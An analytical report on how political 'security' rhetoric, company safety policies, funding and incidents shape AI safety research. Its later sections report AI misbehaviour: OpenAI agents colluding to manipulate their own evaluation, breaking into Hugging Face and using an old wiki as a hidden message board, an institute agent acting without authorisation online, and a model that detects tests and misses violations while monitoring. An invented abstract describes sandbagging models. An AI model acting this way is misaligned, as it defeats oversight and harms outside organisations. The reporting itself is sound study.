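The same revision affected research topics more directly. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it causes needed society-wide solutions. It also created research categories that included models copying themselves, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), and committed to developing better ways to measure these capabilities. OpenAI reduced its attention to social harms and promised work on loss of control two months after Kyle made a similar change in Britain, but no minister had instructed it to do so.

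Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
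| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that race language usually describes, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it made no firm commitment to delay if its executives believed that a careless rival was about to catch up.

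### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring this policy: tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". It also wrote that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

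This is unusually direct evidence that government priorities influenced a company's safety rules. Anthropic had hoped governments would eventually require similar safeguards of every developer, but the political climate made that less likely. It did not claim that ministers had persuaded it to hurry, so race language may matter most to companies when politicians use it to argue against regulation.

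Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. The economic models only partly support this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a credible commitment by one firm should make its competitors slow down too. Gan found that rivals would slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint would achieve much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, however, every lab puts the same effort into safety, so the model cannot test whether a less careful developer would overtake Anthropic.

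A commitment also has to be believable to influence rivals, and Anthropic's decision may have made all such promises less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outside observers thought the company had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

Others were more sympathetic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described an initial reaction to the change that was rather negative, but emphasised that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had worked on such policies, argued that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. It said the policies would become a minimum for regulation if political will proved strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

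Anthropic's old policy influenced research by requiring some safeguards before a model could be released. To meet its rules on chemical and biological weapons, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The new policy replaces some future requirements with a published list of goals, including unconventional security projects, comprehensive monitoring of the company's AI development, and tests of Claude's behaviour that use interpretability.

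The company still has alignment on its agenda, but it faces weaker consequences if it fails to make progress. It could previously have had to delay a product because a safeguard was unfinished, but now it might only have to admit publicly that it missed a goal. As a result, safety teams could find it harder to get staff and computing power, though it is unclear from the policy alone whether this has happened.

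### Submissions and defence contracts

Companies themselves use race language when they lobby governments, both for less oversight and for more. In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its Action Plan, OpenAI urged it to ensure that American AI prevailed over Chinese AI, and asked for relief from state laws. Anthropic also stressed American leadership in its submission that month, but asked for tighter export controls on chips and more government testing of models.

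By autumn 2026 OpenAI's language had changed, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "pacing the frontier" through collective action by companies, government intervention and international collaboration. Most of its proposals concerned cyber security. It recommended that governments help defenders fix weaknesses before dangerous hacking capabilities became widely available, and cited a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents as evidence that standards were too low. OpenAI also described the break-in as misaligned behaviour, so in this case it was using security framing to argue for alignment and monitoring.

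Anthropic has also adapted its vocabulary. It plans to argue for government action on safety partly in terms of "national security interests" and "economic competitiveness". Only the wording seems to have changed, since the company still wants governments to require safeguards.

The effect of military work is much harder to assess. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* noted that the full text of Google's and OpenAI's later classified agreements with the department was not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these agreements fund safety research, restrict its publication or do not address it.

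A study could compare companies' published safety research before and after they began military work. But several leading American developers won military contracts in the same month, which leaves few similar companies without contracts as a comparison group. Any change in their publications might also reflect new models or commercial secrecy.

### Commercial rivalry and common rules

The labs in Gan's model race even though it contains no governments and no rivalry between countries. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing commercial competition closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If that risk is 25%, it closes 69%. These figures assume that competition is removed before the other cause of racing, which is that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65% of the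 gap in the first case and 44% in the second. Commercial competition could therefore produce most of the hurry that critics attribute to race language.

Government language could still affect whether companies face a common rule. In September 2026 the chip designer Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Gan, it provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could make companies safer, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

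Other governments and some American states have continued to impose rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Race language in Washington may have made similar federal rules less likely, but it did not remove these obligations.

Many employees see commercial and national rivalry as parts of one problem. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The statement is good evidence that staff feel this pressure, but it does not show how much of it comes from political rhetoric rather than competitors' actions.

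### Safety spending after the incidents

The largest recent increases in companies' safety work followed accidents. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety framework, after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

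OpenAI also began requiring a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

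A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to accept such an expense. However, monitoring is mostly control work, and paying to run it is not the same as funding new research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also presents more alignment research as part of the company's response. OpenAI had already given money to Britain's Alignment Project before these incidents, so the incidents cannot explain all of its support for alignment research.

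In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would create demand for researchers who can build and criticise safety cases. Earlier that month, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had reported on the company's change of tone, highlighting the remark that racing "at all costs seems absurd".

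At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law to slow frontier development. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展*, 2026). Both companies cited their own delays. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September after a series of incidents, and Anthropic had postponed a new model's initial training by six weeks for reasons it said were unrelated to any incident.

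Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would protect cautious companies from falling behind. This matches the Chicago model, in which firms may support regulation because it relieves pressure on them to sacrifice safety, so their proposal could reflect real concern, self-interest or both. The proposal did not mention government enforcement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had already warned in October that getting every frontier developer to agree would be difficult.

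The companies also lack a good way to measure when a model has reached the limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not fully capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

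## How individual researchers choose and describe their work

Institutes, grant-makers and companies decide which work to fund, but individual researchers still choose among the funded problems and decide how to describe them. Hardly anyone seems to have asked safety researchers whether government language affects either decision. The closest evidence comes from surveys about other questions, and from what researchers publish, which grants they can apply for and why they change jobs.

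### What researchers say

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why so few of them study people directly instead of testing models. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much various obstacles had affected them. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, while concerns about careers and publication averaged about 1. Politics was not on the list, so the survey cannot show whether it was an obstacle.

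Money clearly affects what researchers choose to work on. One interviewee had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. With a gap that large, a funder can change how researchers study a problem without telling them which topics to study.

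Supervisors also influence these choices, especially for students. One doctoral student had an adviser who wanted only to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, which is relabelling for a supervisor rather than a minister. Another interviewee thought that "aesthetically changing" the terms and motivations of research on how people use computers might make it appeal more to safety researchers.

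Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and 71% of respondents worked in academia. The interviewees volunteered and were probably more interested than most researchers in studying people. Their accounts are good evidence that some researchers disguise their interests, but they don't show how many do.

Beliefs about AI may also influence what researchers choose to work on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, examined how different safety arguments changed their views. Someone who becomes convinced that AI could be catastrophic has a reason to work on the problem whatever ministers say, but the survey did not cover why people had chosen their topics.

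Peers may also influence what researchers choose to work on. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks and shared jargon, and warned that members might end up thinking alike. Newcomers could learn from their peers which problems are considered respectable long before they read a government strategy.

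### Safety, security, reliability or assurance

Ministers prompted the latest argument about what to call the field, but researchers have their own reasons for wanting different terms, including precision. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two terms by intent. Roughly, safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate harm. This distinction works well for a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and for a vandal who alters the sign. It is harder to apply to one of the cases alignment researchers worry about most, a model that deceives its developers, because no person intended the harm but the model behaves much like an attacker.

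*Not All Anquan Is the Same* uses the British renaming to argue that Chinese should make a similar distinction, with *anbao* for security and *anquan* only for safety. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its proposals by cost-effectiveness. The paper notes that "control" can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of guardrails, and that unclear terms could harm public debate as well as research.

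Other researchers may hope that a new name will attract funders. *Expert Survey* (2025) has "Reliability & Security" in its full title, although its organisers had invited respondents to a survey on "Assurance and Reliability". They asked which technical advances would most reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Most people in the field would call work on such advances safety research. The organisers wanted to guide both philanthropies and government agencies, and an American official in 2025 would probably have found "reliability" easier to defend than "safety".

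Each alternative to "safety" leaves something out. "Reliability" doesn't cover whether a model has the right goal, since a model can reliably pursue the wrong one. "Security" suggests an outside attacker. "Assurance" means producing evidence that a system is fit for use, which does not improve an unfit system. It was also already the name of one part of the field. A note in CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* traces the term to a 2018 scheme in which DeepMind researchers divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance.

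In April 2025, two months after Britain had dropped the word "safety", scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and agreed to keep it. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best-known international list of research priorities. It describes safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure, so it treats the rival terms as parts of safety rather than replacements for it. Its priorities cover assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after deployment.

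Critics disagree about what would be lost by replacing "safety" with "security", partly because researchers were already divided over whether "safety" should cover problems such as bias (Semafor, *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*). *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that the greater loss came earlier, when "AI safety" gained political and financial support and overshadowed AI ethics. On this view, a researcher who studies racial discrimination had little to lose when the name changed, because the field had already left that work out.

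### One experiment in two vocabularies

The same experiment can fit several of these names. In the invented abstract below, researchers secretly train some models to do badly whenever they recognise a test. They then make small random changes to every model's parameters. These changes interfere with the trained underperformance more than with the underlying ability, so a model that suddenly improves was probably holding back.

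| Part of the abstract | Safety vocabulary | Assurance vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A misaligned model may deceive its overseers about dangerous capabilities. | An AI component's test results may not predict its performance in service. |
| Method | We trained 25 of 50 models to hide their abilities, then randomly altered all 50. | We prepared 50 components, 25 with invalid test results, then randomly altered all 50. |
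| Result | We caught 21 of the 25 deceptive models and wrongly accused two honest ones. | We detected 21 of the 25 invalid results, with two false alarms. |
| Use | Developers could check for deception before release. | Buyers could check components before certifying them. |

A search for "misaligned", "deceive" and "deception" would find the first version and miss the second. If the researchers published the first in 2024 and a follow-up in the second version's wording in 2026, a keyword count would suggest they had moved from safety to assurance, even though their research had not changed.

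A count of terms in abstracts can just as easily fail to show a real change of topic, for example if the researchers begin to study whether chatbots help fraudsters but still open their abstracts with a sentence about dangerous capabilities.

Silva used a language model because it takes context into account, so it can do better than a keyword search with words like "alignment", which can refer to human values or to matching up two images. But Silva gave the model only titles and abstracts, and had a separate class for research on the reliability of deployed systems. The model might well have put the second version in that class, leaving it out of the safety total. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a count of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, relies on titles alone, so it is even more sensitive to a change of wording.

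A better test would be to remove the first and last rows, restate the method and result in neutral language, and ask specialists to classify what remained. The specialists could also compare the datasets and earlier studies that the researchers used. This would take much longer than counting words, which is probably why most studies of the field rely on titles and abstracts.

Several papers in Silva's data found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm particular groups, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this harm as an ethical failure, though they could have presented it as a safety failure, since companies use these methods to make models safer. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms.

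### Counting safety papers

The most familiar estimate of the field's size comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Its report *The state of global AI research*, which examined growth from 2017 to 2022, estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research. An update with data to the end of 2023, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found an especially large increase that year. *How we define AI safety* explains that there was no accepted definition of safety research, so the team wrote its own and had staff test it on articles over several rounds. The definition was broad and went beyond existential risk.

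Newer counts give very different shares, mainly because they measure different things.

- Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and counted only safety research on highly capable systems. Its share rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.
- *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at generative AI papers from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and counted "safety and reliability" together. By its figures these made up 20% of the companies' papers and 14% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing.

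These figures don't show that safety grew from 2% of AI research to 20%, because the estimates use different totals and "safety" can refer to quite different work. The first total includes robotics papers, for example, but the last doesn't. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of papers up to November 2023, found that many concerned safe reinforcement learning, which includes teaching a system to explore without doing damage. An alignment researcher might not count teaching a robot to avoid walls as safety research.

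Georgetown's latest figures, in *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide. Silva found 2,182 in a similar period. Annual output grew by 66% in the United States, 119% in Britain and 365% in China. The American growth rate is the lowest among the ten leading countries, but the United States started from the largest base. These figures all end before Britain renamed its institute, so they cannot show any effect of the change.

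The timing of the growth in Silva's count does not suggest that security language caused it. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, so the sharpest proportional rise came before the renaming. Because conferences choose papers months before they meet, researchers had also submitted many of the 2025 papers before or soon after Kyle's speech.

In Silva's data, ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 (4.6% of the total) to 1,213 in 2025 (6.0%). Papers that focused on race remained between 5% and 7% of ethics research. Silva is right that this work did not spread into the conferences where most safety research appears, but that does not mean it was displaced.

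Some of Silva's results follow from the definitions. Under the instructions, research on social bias was usually classified as ethics, so a low number of safety papers about race was partly inevitable. Silva acknowledges this and adds measures that do not depend on the classification. For example, 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Agreement with a second language model was good on which papers to keep for closer study, but weaker on whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper for it to count (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46).

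Under the narrow definition, only 28 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although governments and companies often discuss these risks. Interpretability alone accounted for 761 papers. Researchers may do more work on these risks than these counts show, because public institutes, companies and non-profits often publish it on their own websites, and some of it is secret.

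### Philanthropic money as a buffer

A researcher whose topic falls out of favour with ministers can keep working on it if a foundation will pay. Philanthropists funded safety research before governments did. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a 2019 grant of $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, which trains alignment researchers and was then a side project by some students connected with Stanford. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute four years later.

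Foundations and their partners offered money for a wide range of work in 2026:

- Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on alignment, interpretability and control, and was willing to spend substantially more, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a grant listing.
- Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, and others of $1 million to more than $5 million, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. It wanted research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems.
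- Coefficient Giving set aside $10 million to $30 million for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).
- The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

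Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on AI governance in a call that closed in January. It sought founders for new safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*. Companies give smaller sums for outside research. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects on open models, including studies of how alignment fails.

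These topics show little sign of following government language. The largest technical call listed here is for alignment, interpretability and control. Coefficient Giving's health programme pays for research on social effects, which the British institute's ministers had partly excluded. The Schmidt Sciences call describes research that would be familiar to alignment teams, although its word "trustworthy" sounds like a softer alternative to "safety". The Foresight Institute, which funds researchers in San Francisco and Berlin, lists "Secure AI" as a focus area but kept "safety" in the title of its call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

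The funding call about middle powers is the most likely example of political influence. It discusses chip supply chains, data centres and national leverage, as ministers do when they talk about sovereignty. But the funders want countries to use that leverage to make AI safer and to help the great powers coordinate, which is almost the opposite of trying to win a race. Geopolitical events could have inspired the call even without political speeches. Showing whether the funders' priorities had changed would require comparing this call with their earlier ones.

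The buffer depends heavily on the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders plan to give away 80% of theirs. Only part of this money will go to safety.

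Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that several major donors were heavily exposed to AI. A fall in the leading AI companies' value could therefore reduce safety funding. Chen asked how likely these companies were to lose most of their value or revenue within two years. One person consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher.

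Government rhetoric can therefore indirectly influence, through funding, researchers it would not otherwise reach. If ministers cite the AI race to argue for lighter regulation, and investors then value AI companies more highly, donors will have more money for alignment research. Strict regulation could do the reverse, making companies safer but shrinking the fortunes that pay for independent research. Nobody has measured either effect.

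### Changing jobs

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many safety researchers move between government, companies and non-profits each year. Individual cases show that people move for very different reasons.

Resolution is the best-documented example. Three of its founders came from the British institute and four from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Irving had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he has worked in all three sectors. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. Of its grant, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, which protects its researchers from ministers' influence but leaves them dependent on one foundation.

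The founders considered joining an AI company instead, where they would have had easier access to models. They stayed independent partly so that they could speak out loudly if alignment proved too difficult. They also believed that company safety teams had settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work would pull newcomers towards the same ones. This is rare direct testimony that an employer can change what researchers study, though people starting a rival organisation have a reason to describe companies unfavourably. The founders did not mention government language among their reasons.

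Other departures are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Chris Fall gave no reason for leaving the US centre after a few months as director (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Even a complete count of moves would show little about political influence unless it recorded people's reasons.

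Philanthropic money can make it easier to leave a government post. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to consider higher salaries to compete for staff. But this mainly benefits experienced people. Resolution does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that recruiting senior people will leave fewer opportunities for newcomers. Students who want to work on alignment may therefore depend more on universities, training programmes and public grants, where a change in government priorities is more likely to affect them.

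## Whether rhetoric leads research or follows it

Researchers also influence governments by briefing ministers, signing open letters and reporting accidents, so official language may follow research more often than it leads it. If so, a match between what ministers talk about and what researchers study is poor evidence that ministers influenced the research. Both groups could also be reacting to the same event.

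### The British letter of November 2026

The clearest recent case comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, expressed concern about recursive self-improvement in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026). The institute's *Technical primer* defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention.

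Companies had already automated much of that research. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A German blog post about the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), adds that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring had flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people had looked at about 50.

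The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were not reassuring either. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour there harder to trust. When testers used it to check another model's records, it missed 19% of known safety violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

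The institute's directors concluded that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They were describing the alignment problem, 21 months after ministers had renamed the institute to emphasise security.

The next day Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he read out the directors' main conclusion, which they called highly uncertain: AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them.

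Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Human control means that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Safety researchers would recognise these aims as alignment, monitoring and control.

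The letter clearly influenced the speech, since Burnham quoted it, but it cannot have produced the G20 plan. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that plan on 22 September, almost ten weeks earlier. The language of control was not new either. By 28 September, *Statement* (Brakel, 2026) was responding to a joint declaration by heads of state titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

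Burnham could have heard about self-improving AI from several other people. In mid-October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) described companies as warning of its dangers while working to build it. Campaigners attacked one of those companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), twelve days before Burnham spoke. He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, and the letter is dated the next day.

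The government seems to have planned the publicity. It put Burnham's statement and the letter online ten minutes apart, and the institute published its primer the same day. Burnham, the prime minister, had asked for the letter to be published. He already wanted an agreement, so he had good reason to release evidence for one.

Still, the letter probably did change Burnham's emphasis. According to the institute, in September he had committed Britain to work towards standards for developing AI "securely and with appropriate transparency". By the end of November, he was putting human control first. The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before does not explain this change well. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) presents the attack as the background to his warning, but an attack by people using AI is a reason to talk about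 misuse and cyber defence, which Burnham did in a separate part of his statement.

The prime minister also influenced the institute. On 12 October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how staff would help deliver the commitment he made in a September speech, by working with companies on new practices and controls. The speech came before this programme of technical work, although the institute also attributed the work to rapid progress in AI.

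The G20 plan may achieve little abroad. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, and Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that Trump rejects global AI rules. At home, ministers are putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The institute, however, must publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The speech is therefore likely to affect research first by changing how the institute's own staff spend their time.

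### The warnings of 2023

The first AI safety summit also followed public warnings. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Rishi Sunak's government announced the summit on 7 June and held it on 1 and 2 November.

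Official language changed over the same months. When ministers gave the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million in April, they talked about sovereign capabilities as well as safety. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. The warnings seem to have influenced ministers, who then created a body that employed safety researchers, so here rhetoric both followed research and led it.

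The dates leave some doubt about whether the warnings prompted the summit. Eight days is very little time to decide on an international summit. Sunak had also discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the May statement came out. All three signed it, so it was partly a warning from companies. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the March letter, and ministers and researchers may both have been reacting to that model.

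### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident can change research and rhetoric at once, without either influencing the other. In July 2026, according to ai-monitor, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

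Britain's AI Security Institute also had an accident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber security challenge that staff ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff noticed on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour and disclosed it a week later.

For working out cause and effect, the date people learned of an incident matters more than the date it happened. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, date the first escapes at OpenAI to May in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the company disclosed little before the end of July. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that another OpenAI incident, in which agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, became public only around the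 start of September. A researcher at OpenAI could have changed topic because of these events months before a minister or an academic had heard of them.

The incidents are a useful test because no minister chose their date or subject. If official talk about control and research on containment both increased from August, the incidents would explain this better than either influencing the other. The September declaration by heads of state fits that explanation. However, the test is weakened because the British government changed at almost the same time, when Burnham became prime minister in July.

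Some of the relevant research also came before both the public incidents and Burnham's rhetoric. In May the institute published *Loss of Oversight*. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring says this report warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### Rival explanations

Rhetoric is only one possible cause of a shift in research. Each of the others should also have effects that rhetoric would not.

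| Explanation | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| More capable models | Institutes everywhere take up the same topics, whatever their names |
| Incidents | Work on the type of accident increases soon after disclosure, in companies as well as governments |
| Company money | Growth is concentrated in the topics and institutions that companies fund |
| General budget cuts | Research shrinks even on topics that ministers praise |
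| A change of government | Priorities change in other policy areas too, at about the same time |

These explanations overlap. A more capable model can cause a worse accident, which may persuade a company to fund safety research and a minister to give a speech about it. Controlling for incidents would then remove part of the effect of more capable models. Companies' expectations can also matter before any accident happens. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic had told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. A safety team that believed this would have reason to change its plans regardless of what politicians were saying.

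A change of government is the hardest of these causes to separate from rhetoric, because new ministers bring new language, budgets and officials at the same time. The administration that set the American centre's 2025 mandate was also changing science policy in general. Britain had the same government before and after Kyle's announcement, so the renaming there is a somewhat better test of rhetoric's own effect.

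### How to tell them apart

The order of events can rule out a cause but rarely establishes one. The letter to Burnham came after the G20 plan, so it did not produce it, and Kyle's speech did not produce ARIA's earlier grants for safe AI. But the order of events cannot establish that the September speech caused the institute's work on standards, because staff may already have been planning that work. Job advertisements, draft budgets and internal proposals would date the start of such work more accurately than publications do.

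Researchers can also compare the British institute with institutes that kept "safety" in their names, such as those in Canada and Singapore. If all of them moved towards cyber security when models became better at hacking, the British name probably made little difference. If only the British institute moved, its name or the mandate that came with it is a more likely cause.

Another approach is to compare topics within one institute, which holds the budget, the director and the country constant. Bias and overreliance on AI are a good pair because both are social harms and both call for studies of how models affect people. Of the two, Kyle excluded only bias, and the institute later took up only overreliance. This suggests that the exclusion mattered, but it does not show that security language did, since a minister could have excluded bias without using the word "security".

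### A worked example

Economists often combine the first two approaches in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed in the group that experienced a policy, then subtract how much it changed in a group that did not. The remainder is their estimate of the policy's effect.

Suppose two institutes record the share of staff time they spend on misuse research. A government renames one to emphasize security, and the other keeps its name.

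| | A year before the renaming | At the renaming | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed institute | 24% | 30% | 50% |
| Institute that kept its name | 18% | 20% | 32% |
| Gap in percentage points | 6 | 10 | 18 |

After the renaming, misuse research grew by 20 points at the renamed institute and by 12 at the other. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 20 points to the renaming. Difference-in-differences assumes that 12 of them would have happened anyway, perhaps because models improved, and attributes only the other 8 to the renaming.

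That estimate assumes that the two institutes would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The first column casts doubt on this. The gap was already widening by 4 points a year before the renaming, and it kept widening at the same rate afterwards, by 8 points in two years. The renaming may therefore have had no effect.

The estimate could also be too low. Safety institutes test models together and share methods, so the second institute might have taken up misuse research because the first one did. Subtracting the second institute's 12 points would then remove part of the effect.

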